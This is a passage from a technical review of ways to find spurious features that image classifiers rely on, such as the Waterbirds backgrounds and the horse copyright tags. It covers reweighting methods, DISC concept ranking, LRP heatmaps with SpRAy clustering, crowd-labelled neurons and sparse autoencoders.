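where L₁ and L₂ are the usual losses of the first and second networks on that image. Suppose the first network gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the second 70%. The weight is then 0.03, and the image hardly matters. If the probabilities are 5% and 50%, the weight is 0.81. With 99.5% of the digits in their usual colour, the method raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the true groups, reached 59.7%.

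*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses an even simpler method. It trains one network in the standard way for a limited time, then trains a second on the same data, with each image the first network misclassified repeated many times. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for *Learning from Failure* and 91.4% for Group DRO with the true groups. On CelebA it rose from 47.2% to 81.1%. The first network's mistakes are less informative if it trains for too short or too long a time, so the researchers chose when to stop it using validation images that people had labelled by group.

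The list contains more images from other groups than these results suggest. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where standard training does worst, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues give for the other groups, about 53% of the list must have been waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. They think these images were listed because waterbirds are rare overall. The images were still useful for training, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the improvement evidently depends on the mixture of groups in the list and not on the particular images.

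A network that trains for long enough memorises the exceptions to its rule, so its mistakes can no longer be used to identify them. To guard against this, one variant randomly splits the training images into two sets and trains the reference network only on the first, using the loss from *Learning from Failure*. After each pass, it moves images that fit the network's rule into the first set and images that contradict it into the second. The network therefore trains on fewer and fewer exceptions, and the final two sets serve as environments for an invariant learner. The variant aims to make the network rely on the easiest attribute even when a core attribute predicts the labels better, which is the case where EIIL fails.

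### Images whose predicted class changes under blur

The methods so far need either a network from early in training or a way to keep it from learning the exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, from August 2026, instead starts from a fully trained network that makes almost no mistakes on its training images. It argues that such a network classifies the images that fit the correlation by one shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorise the exceptions one by one, which should make its answers on them fragile. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the coarse layout and colours, so it should change many of the memorised answers without disrupting the shared rule.

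The procedure flags an image if blurring changes its predicted class. The blur covers an area 21 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of the image. On Waterbirds it flagged these shares of each group:

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

It flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) were real exceptions. Those 169 made up 70.4% of all the exceptions. The researcher then retrained the network with equal weight on each pseudo-group, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with the true groups reached 85.8%.

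The method is attractive for detection because it works on a network that is already trained, and no one has to choose when to stop training or set a threshold for the score. But the evidence comes from one dataset, one training run and one amount of blur. Blurring may also suit this dataset, because a lake is still recognisable when blurred. A spurious attribute that consists of fine detail, such as small print in the corner of an X-ray, would disappear, and the images whose predictions change might then be the ones that fit the correlation.

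### What a person sees in the flagged images

All of these methods return sets of images without naming the spurious attribute, such as the background, so a person has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. How hard that is depends on how the images are arranged. The table shows what someone would find on Waterbirds after sorting the flagged images by class. The figures follow from the rates that Liu and colleagues and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* report for each group.

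| Images shown | Landbirds that are on water | Waterbirds that are on land |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged by *Just Train Twice* | about 95% | about 26% |
| Flagged by blur | 34% | 51% |

Nearly every landbird flagged by *Just Train Twice* is on water, which would be easy to notice. With blur, half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, which would stand out to anyone who knows that the usual figure is one in twenty. Without the sorting, the first method's list would look like ordinary waterbirds with some odd pictures mixed in. Creager and colleagues also suggested examining inferred environments to find where a model fails, but left this for later work.

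In Waterbirds, a person can easily spot the spurious attribute, since the background fills most of the image and is easy to name. If the flagged X-rays differed from the rest by a faint trace of the scanner, a person could study them for a long time without finding it.

### Discover and Cure

In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) use named concepts to describe how environments differ. Their method, DISC, takes a list of concepts that people have chosen in advance and ranks them by how much each concept's connection to a class changes between environments.

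The list, which they call a concept bank, has 224 entries, such as "stripes", "bamboo", "bed" and "beak", in six categories: colour, texture, nature, city, household and others. For each entry, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, to produce 200 pictures. Generated pictures have an advantage over photographs here, because in one collection of photographs many of the trees appeared with people, such as hikers, and a network could have confused the two.

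DISC then proceeds in these steps:

1. Represent each concept as a direction inside the classifier. The program feeds the classifier 150 pictures of the concept and 150 pictures of other concepts, and finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of embeddings. The direction at right angles to this boundary, vᵢ, stands for concept i.
2. Infer the environments. A network with standard training supplies an embedding and a prediction for every image, and a clustering algorithm divides each class into two or three clusters of similar images. An environment consists of one cluster from each class. Because no cluster in one class belongs naturally with any particular cluster in another, the program keeps changing the pairings.
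3. For each environment j, compute Mⱼ, the slope of the average error in that environment with respect to the weights of the classifier's last layer. It shows how the classifier would change if it trained on that environment alone.
4. Multiply vᵢ by Mⱼ. The result has one number for each class, which measures how strongly the change would tie concept i to that class.
5. Take the class to which the concept is most strongly tied overall, and compute how much its number varies across the environments:

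Sᵢ = Varⱼ (vᵢ · Mⱼ).

Wu and colleagues call Sᵢ the concept sensitivity and rank the concepts by it. If one cluster of cat pictures comes from bedrooms and another from gardens, a model trained on the first would associate "bed" with "cat" and a model trained on the second would not, so "bed" gets a high score. The shape of a cat should matter about equally in both clusters, so it should get a low score.

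DISC repairs the classifier by blending pictures of the high-scoring concepts into images of the other classes, for example beds into pictures of dogs. It recomputes the scores after every pass through the data, because removing one spurious correlation can strengthen another.

### How good the names are

Wu and colleagues tested DISC on four datasets, including MetaShift, FMoW and ISIC. MetaShift has photographs of cats and dogs. In the training set, the cats appear with sofas and beds, and the dogs with benches and bicycles. FMoW has satellite images of buildings and land from different parts of the world. ISIC has pictures of skin lesions with seven spurious attributes, such as rulers and ink marks. Their correlations with the labels are reversed in the test set.

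Blending in any pictures might help repair the classifier, even if the ranking found the wrong concepts. The researchers therefore also ran a version that picked concepts at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Standard training | DISC with random concepts | DISC with ranked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 64.5% | 72.6% |
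| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| ISIC | 0.364 | 0.493 | 0.551 |

The ranking made the largest difference on MetaShift, where it added eight points. On Waterbirds it added less than three, and most of the improvement over standard training came without it. The method also gave extra weight to the small groups in Waterbirds, so it did use group labels on that dataset. On skin lesions it scored 0.551, which beat all eleven other methods tested, the best of which reached 0.455, but is still only slightly better than guessing.

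The concept names are more direct evidence. For landbirds, the top three were "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot". The first two match the bamboo and broadleaf forest backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues pasted in. But for Waterbirds the researchers had limited the bank to colours, textures and nature, so the ranking could not have chosen "bird" or "beak" by mistake. MetaShift provides better evidence that the score can tell spurious attributes from core ones, because all six categories were available, with concepts such as "cat", "paw" and "ear", and the top three for cats were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain".

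On the skin lesions, the top three were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". By a standard measure of association, the attributes most strongly correlated with the label included rulers (0.411), ink (0.215) and gel bubbles (0.184). The bank had no entry for "ruler", and Wu and colleagues interpreted "stripes" as a stand-in for it because the marks on a ruler look like stripes. They already had the list of true attributes when they did this. A developer who saw only "stripes" might have thought it meant a pattern in the skin, which could be a real sign of disease.

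The researchers tested such substitutions by deleting the correct concepts from the bank. Without "bamboo" and "forest", the top concepts for landbirds became "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Without "sofa" and "bed", the top concepts for cats became "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.2 points. A missing concept therefore does little harm if the bank contains a closely related one. But a bank of words like "leather" and "bamboo" may contain nothing related to the hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found all over the X-rays.

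The score also assumes that a core attribute consists of many concepts that each contribute very little, as in the simplified model where Wu and colleagues prove that DISC beats standard training. A core attribute that is prominent but not always visible would not fit. Webbed feet, for instance, are a core attribute of many waterbirds but are easier to see on land than in the water, so their score could vary between environments as much as a spurious attribute's. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that if every training picture of a cat included a bed, nothing in the data would show that the bed is not part of the cat.

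People therefore still write the bank, decide which categories suit a dataset, and interpret the ranking. Wu and colleagues think choosing the categories takes little effort and suggest that an image-recognition program could do it by listing the objects in the dataset. For the skin lesions, such a program might have added "ruler" to the bank, so no one would have had to guess what "stripes" meant.

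## Clustering heatmaps to find a model's strategies

*Discover and Cure* can only rank concepts that someone has put in its concept bank. A developer can avoid writing such a list by checking which parts of an image the trained classifier's predictions depend on. This is the most direct approach, because a spurious attribute does harm only if the classifier relies on it. It can also save labour. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, consider it hopeless to search millions of training images for odd patterns, and propose analysing the model to learn about the data indirectly.

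### The wolf and the snow

The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that image. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

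They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same images with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

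The explanations probably helped, but no comparison group took a second look without them. The task was also easy, since snow accounted for all ten predictions and nearly half the students had thought of it unaided. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether people can find an attribute they have no reason to suspect.

Later writers have also overstated the result. The researchers made a bad classifier on purpose, using logistic regression (a weighted sum) on inputs from an early layer of a neural network. But *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the result as showing that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow.

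### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied the horse pictures with source tags, made their heatmaps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score for a class among the pixels of the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

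A network computes its score layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons before it by weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative sum with zero. LRP works backwards from the score. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score, and every neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

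R(i←k) = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum runs over all neurons h that feed k. The relevance of neuron i is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

By the conservation property, each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixels' relevances add up to the score. Pixels with positive relevance count as evidence for the class, and pixels with negative relevance count as evidence against it.

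As an example, take a "horse" classifier with only two inputs, a tag with the value 1 and a horse shape with the value 2. They feed two hidden neurons, A and B, which feed the output:

- A = 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4
- B = −1 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2
- score = 3 × A + 1 × B = 12 + 2 = 14

In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 12 and B receives 2. Three quarters of A's value came from the tag, so the tag gets 9 of the 12. B's value of 2 consists of −1 from the tag and 3 from the shape, so the tag gets −1/2 of B's relevance and the shape gets 3/2 of it.

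| Relevance passed back from | To the tag | To the horse shape |
|---|---|---|
| A (12) | 9 | 3 |
| B (2) | −1 | 3 |
| Total (14) | 8 | 6 |

The heatmap would show the tag as more important than the horse's shape. However, a feature's relevance can differ from how much the score falls when that feature is removed. Removing the tag lowers the score from 14 to 6, a fall of 8, which matches its relevance. Removing the shape lowers the score from 14 to 9, a fall of 5, although its relevance is 6, because B's sum becomes negative and the neuron outputs zero. A heatmap can therefore suggest what a classifier relies on, but confirming it takes an experiment.

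Conservation does not make a heatmap correct either. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the score conserve the total and that some of them are meaningless. If neurons A and B split their relevance according to the size of each contribution and ignored its sign, the tag would get 9.5 and the shape 4.5. These also add up to 14, but they hide that the tag counted against "horse" in neuron B. A heatmap can also be useful without conserving the total. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared several variants by scrambling each image's regions, most relevant first, and measuring how fast the score fell. For the classifier that used the tags, the best variant adds a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and so loses or creates some relevance.

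### Reading heatmaps one at a time

The horse pictures belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years without noticing the tags. The model that relied on the tags was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Its average precision for horses, which measures how well it ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.45%. A neural network that did not use the tags scored 81.60%, so the two models' reliance on different evidence was not apparent from their test scores.

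*Analyzing Classifiers* reports that individual heatmaps showed the relevance for "horse" concentrated in the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a copyright tag. The average of many heatmaps highlighted the same corner.

Reading a random sample of heatmaps becomes unreliable when an attribute is rare. The tag is on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who reads ten heatmaps at random has an 11% chance of seeing none with a tag. If only one picture in a hundred had a tag, that chance would be 90%, and they would have to read about 300 heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The other heatmaps might look sensible, and one odd heatmap might look like an accident. A person would also have to repeat the work for every class.

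### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heatmaps first, so that a person only has to look at a few groups. Each group should correspond to a strategy, meaning a set of images that the classifier recognises by similar features. The method works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. The main results were the same for grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
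3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its k most similar ones, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. A matrix W records a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a matrix with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal.
5. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per heatmap, that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
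6. Use each heatmap's entries in these eigenvectors as its new coordinates, and let an ordinary clustering algorithm group heatmaps that are close together.
7. Have a person look at the clusters and work out what the classifier is using in each.

The Laplacian is useful because, for any list of numbers v with one entry per heatmap,

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. The result is zero if linked heatmaps always have equal numbers. When the graph consists of four separate pieces, each piece can have its own number without adding anything to the sum, and L has exactly four eigenvalues of zero. In real data a few links usually connect the pieces, so the first eigenvalues are merely small and a jump follows. This jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian, which lets them compare classes with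 different numbers of images.)

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide pictures

The tag probably appears twice because the method compares heatmaps cell by cell, and resizing pictures of different shapes moves the tag to different cells.

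In the same analysis of the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs similar, but it dominates the heatmaps. The neural network's heatmaps for horses also formed a single cluster.

The hurdles example shows an advantage of heatmaps over comparing accuracy between groups. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles, while the neural network used the rider's knees and the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Comparing accuracy would suggest that both classifiers relied on the hurdles, because both recognised a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles.

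### The border of the aeroplane pictures

People had already found the horse tag by reading heatmaps, so finding it again shows only that SpRAy can recover a known attribute. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that it can find unknown ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with the aeroplanes. SpRAy then found large eigengaps for this class and a small cluster of heatmaps with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

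The network requires square images, so the researchers padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue stripes, which the network learned to use. An expert on aircraft would have had no reason to suspect this, because the stripes were not in the original photographs.

To check, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise reduced the "aeroplane" score the most, while a uniform sky blue reduced it much less. Sky-blue stripes raised the score on pictures of other things. This confirmed that the network relied on the stripes, although it still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

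### What the grouping leaves to people

Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy "semi-automated". The program computes the heatmaps, groups them and indicates which classes have distinct clusters. People then describe what the heatmaps in each cluster have in common and decide whether it is spurious.

The second decision does not follow from the first. In the horse example, the researchers treated "horse and rider" as a valid strategy and the hurdles as a suspicious one, but neither the rider nor the hurdles are part of the horse. Someone sorting photographs by sport might accept both. As in the habitat example from Steinmann and colleagues, the answer depends on the task. Anders and colleagues say it often also depends on expectations and expert knowledge.

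Even looking at the clusters takes considerable work in a collection such as ImageNet, which has millions of images and many classes. Anders and colleagues added a score, τ, that ranks the classes for inspection. For each of several ways of clustering a class, the program measures how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread within them, and τ is the average. A high τ means only that the heatmaps fall into distinct groups, although Anders and colleagues describe it as a measure of "Clever Hans'ness". The aeroplane class, for example, could score highly without any spurious attribute if the classifier had one good strategy for aeroplanes in the air and another for aeroplanes on the ground.

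The opposite error is more serious. If a classifier uses the same spurious attribute for every image of a class, the heatmaps may form one large cluster that doesn't stand out. The Fisher vector classifier came close to this with aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by plain sky in the upper half of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps, but less clearly in the eigenvalues. A person should therefore look at the largest cluster as well as the unusual ones.

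### Why a location is not a name

A heatmap marks a place in the image, and the reader has to work out what about that place matters. This was easy for the horse tag, since there was nothing else of interest in the corner. It is harder in an example from the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The researchers added a watermark to every photograph in a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, and usually made it bolder on the smiling ones. The heatmaps of the resulting classifier highlight the watermark. The spurious attribute is how bold the watermark is, since every photograph has one, but a reader might conclude from the heatmaps that the classifier checks whether a watermark is present.

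Spurious attributes that overlap the object are harder still to find, because a reader hopes to see relevance on the object. *Analyzing Classifiers* measures how much a classifier uses the surroundings by dividing the average positive relevance outside a box drawn around the object by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep, but it relied on the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's outline. Its average precision was only 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the neural network, which used the outline.

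The researchers could tell texture from outline because the relevance lay across the fleece in one case and along its edge in the other. Location cannot separate colour from texture, because both occupy the same pixels. Heatmaps also usually discard information about colour. A pixel's red, green and blue values each have their own relevance, and Lapuschkin and colleagues add the three relevances to get one number per pixel. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that used a digit's colour and one that used its shape could both produce heatmaps that highlight the digit.

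### Relevance in deeper layers

Supporters of heatmaps reply that LRP gives a relevance to every neuron between the output and the pixels, as well as to the pixels. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image, and deeper layers tend to represent colour, texture and shape in different channels. SpRAy can cluster images by the relevance of these channels. Two images with relevance on the same pixels would then end up in different clusters if one image's score came from a colour channel and the other's from a shape channel.

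*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses the same idea to split a heatmap into several. The method keeps the relevance of one or more channels in a layer and sets the others to zero before continuing backwards. In the two-input example, keeping only neuron A would give the tag 9 and the shape 3, while keeping only B would give them −1 and 3. The full heatmap adds these up to 8 and 6, so it doesn't show that the tag counts for "horse" in one neuron and against it in the other.

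In one example from the *Reproducibility study*, SpRAy separated two overlapping attributes. Half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red and all the other digits were white. The zeros formed two distinct clusters, one that the classifier recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. But neither cluster was rare, and SpRAy struggled with complex attributes and very small groups in the study's harder tests.

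Using deeper layers also makes the results harder to interpret. Anyone can see that a heatmap highlights the corner of a picture, but a high relevance for channel 212 is uninformative until someone finds out what that channel responds to. Splitting heatmaps by channel works best if each channel stands for a single concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* assumes this for simplicity. Someone also has to choose the layer, and the best choice depends on an attribute that nobody has identified yet.

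## Labelling the features inside a network, by people and by machine

A person can find out what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most, which takes a minute or so. The network can then compute how strongly every other image activates that channel. For example, once someone recognises that a channel responds to rippling water, they can use its activations to sort all the otter pictures by roughly how much water they show.

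Labelling neurons takes much less work than labelling images in a collection like ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images for each of its 1,000 classes. To label an attribute image by image, someone would have to think of it first and then look through every image in a class. The last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, and only a few of them matter much for any one class.

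### Five images per neuron

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Take a robust network. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means that it learned from images that a program had altered slightly in order to mislead it. Such a network is less accurate than an ordinary one, but its neurons are easier to interpret.
2. Find the neurons that matter most for each class. A class's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so the importance of neuron j for class i is r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ, where r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's average output on images that the network assigns to the class and wᵢⱼ is its weight in the sum. Keep the top five.
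3. Collect the five images that activate each neuron most. Add a heatmap for each, and a copy that a program has altered to activate the neuron even more.
4. Show all this to crowd workers, along with a definition and three example pictures of the class. Ask whether the highlighted part belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose one of the last two, the neuron counts as spurious for that class.
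5. Apply the answer to the 65 training images of the class that activate the neuron most.

The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one example the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy exaggerates the wires. This works only with a robust network, because the same alteration in an ordinary network usually looks like noise.

The second step does not depend on whether the network's predictions are right. Singla and others had earlier picked the neurons most closely linked to a network's errors, a method that would miss a spurious attribute that leads to correct answers.

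Singla and Feizi applied the procedure to 232 classes, chosen from those on which several networks did best or worst. Five workers judged each of the resulting 1,160 neurons, and they found 160 (13.8%), from 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three places, so the researchers suggest that a thorough search should look beyond the top five.

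### From five images to hundreds

The fifth step assumes that a neuron responds to the same thing in the 65th image as in the first. To check this, Singla and Feizi showed workers the five of the 65 images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute in both sets.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious. They also applied each answer to more images, the 260 that most activated the neuron, and required at least four of five workers to agree that the attribute stayed the same. Even so, 4,763 of the 5,000 pairs (95.3%) passed.

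Labelling neurons for the 768 new classes cost only about $1,920, or 50 cents per neuron. The 137 workers gave about 19,200 answers at ten cents each. At the average wage of $8 an hour, that is about 240 hours of work.

However, some labels were decided by a single vote. One neuron for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, got three votes for the background or a separate object and two for the animal, so it went into the dataset as spurious. One worker thought the heatmaps highlighted the mountain, and another thought they highlighted the ibex's leg and head. The check on the 260 images would not catch a mistake here, because workers can agree that an attribute stays the same and still disagree about what it is.

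The question workers were asked also suits attributes that occupy a particular place in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss attributes such as gender or race, which a heatmap cannot locate. But Wang and colleagues found signs of race in CelebA. Some neurons for hair colour highlighted faces, and the people in the images that activated these neurons most shared a skin colour that was absent from the images that activated them least.

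For CelebA, Wang and colleagues kept the robust ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes, so they did not need adversarial training on CelebA. The same method worked on Waterbirds, where it revealed neurons that focused entirely on backgrounds. The waterbird images that activated such a neuron least showed the birds on land.

### The hummingbird feeder

A neuron with a high average output tends to represent something that most pictures of the class share, so the method is likely to miss spurious attributes that appear in only some of them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, give the example of bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. When they looked at the five most important neurons for "hummingbird" in the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, all five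 showed similar pictures and none revealed the feeder.

They therefore labelled combinations of neurons. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's output by its weight in the class score and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images of the class differ most. The class score then splits into one contribution per component:

score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

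Because the components describe differences between images, each tends to pick out a different part of the class, such as the pictures with a feeder. (For the same reason, an attribute present in every picture of the class would be hard to find this way.)

To decide which components to inspect, Neuhaus and colleagues used a program that altered a plain grey image to raise one component's contribution. If the result showed a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, this suggested that the feeder alone was enough to trigger the prediction. They call such features harmful. They kept the ten components per class with the most confident predictions, and for each, a machine learning researcher looked at the generated image, the five most activating training images and the heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. A second person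 checked the 337 components that the researcher had marked as spurious and removed 15.

| | Singla and Feizi | Wang and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features shown per class | 5 neurons | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Labellers | 5 crowd workers | 5 crowd workers | 1 researcher, then a check |
| Judged spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) | 322 (3.2%) |
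| Classes affected | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) | 233 (23%) |

The share in the last column is lower partly because the definition is stricter, so it does not mean that ImageNet has fewer spurious attributes than the crowd workers found.

### Whether ordinary networks rely on the same features

All three studies labelled features of a robust network. Few developers would use such a network in practice, so each study had to show that ordinary networks rely on the same attributes.

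Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy fell. Without the noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 95.4% on drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, however, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

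Wang and colleagues object that noise makes the pictures unnatural, that the results depend on how much noise is added, and that some networks have learned to cope with noise in training. They used unaltered images instead. For each image x of class c, they computed a score they call spuriosity,

(1/|S|) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where S is the set of neurons labelled spurious for the class, rᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that output over the class. They then compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. This supports using one network to find the spurious attributes that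 others rely on, at least when they share training data.

Such a gap could also arise because otters on land are harder to recognise for some other reason. In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower when the spurious attribute was prominent. For car wheels, where that attribute was the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2 points lower. Many of these pictures showed a whole car, and ImageNet has separate classes for cars, so "car" was arguably a correct answer that the dataset counted as an error.

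The most direct evidence comes from photographs that contain the spurious attribute without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted 9 million photographs from another collection by the contribution of each spurious component and looked through the top results. Three ordinary networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks also classified some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

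They built a test set from such photographs, with 75 images for each of 100 spurious features. A network's score is its AUC for telling real examples of a class from images of the spurious feature alone, such as hummingbirds from feeders, averaged over the 100 classes. A large ordinary network trained only on ImageNet scored 0.803. The same type of network scored 0.910 if it had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, have their own classes. The researchers only included photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so these scores don't show how often a random picture of a feeder would fool a network.

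### Sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues regard the human labeller as a strength of their method, because a person decides which attributes a classifier should ignore. But they also suggest two ways to do without one. A program could outline the object in each picture and flag any neuron that responds mostly outside the outline, or someone could list possible attributes and let a vision-language model rank the pictures by each. More recent work automates the labelling in other ways, and most of it starts by replacing neurons with features that should be easier to interpret.

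The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's embeddings as combinations of a few features. It has far more units than the embedding has numbers, but only a few may be active at once. In the version used by Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, an embedding z becomes a list of activations f(z), and a second set of weights turns this list back into an approximation ẑ:

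f(z) = ReLU(W₁z), ẑ = W₂f(z).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ f(z)ᵢ,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. To keep both terms small, the autoencoder has to find a set of patterns that each describe part of many images. The hope is that one unit will stand for "sand", another for "turtle shell", and so on, whereas single neurons, in Choi and Lim's view, often respond to several unrelated things.

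Training uses no labels, but a person or a program still has to find out what each unit responds to and decide whether that is spurious for a given class.

### Rules that replace the vote

Choi and Lim trained their autoencoder on embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They call the autoencoder's units "concepts", and *ConceptScope* sorts these concepts for each class in two stages.

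The first stage measures whether CLIP needs the concept to recognise the class. P(x) is the similarity between CLIP's embedding of image x and its embedding of the class name. The program computes two ratios and averages each over the images of the class:

- necessity: P(whole image) / P(image with the concept covered)
- sufficiency: P(only the concept visible) / P(whole image)

Suppose a picture of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". Covering the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.27. The ratios are 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, with a mean of 1.2. Covering the sand lowers the similarity only to 0.29, and the sand alone gives 0.15, so the mean is 0.77. Concepts whose mean is well above the class average count as targets, which correspond to core attributes, and all others count as context.

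In the second stage, a context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. Sand would qualify for leatherback turtles, since about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of them show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

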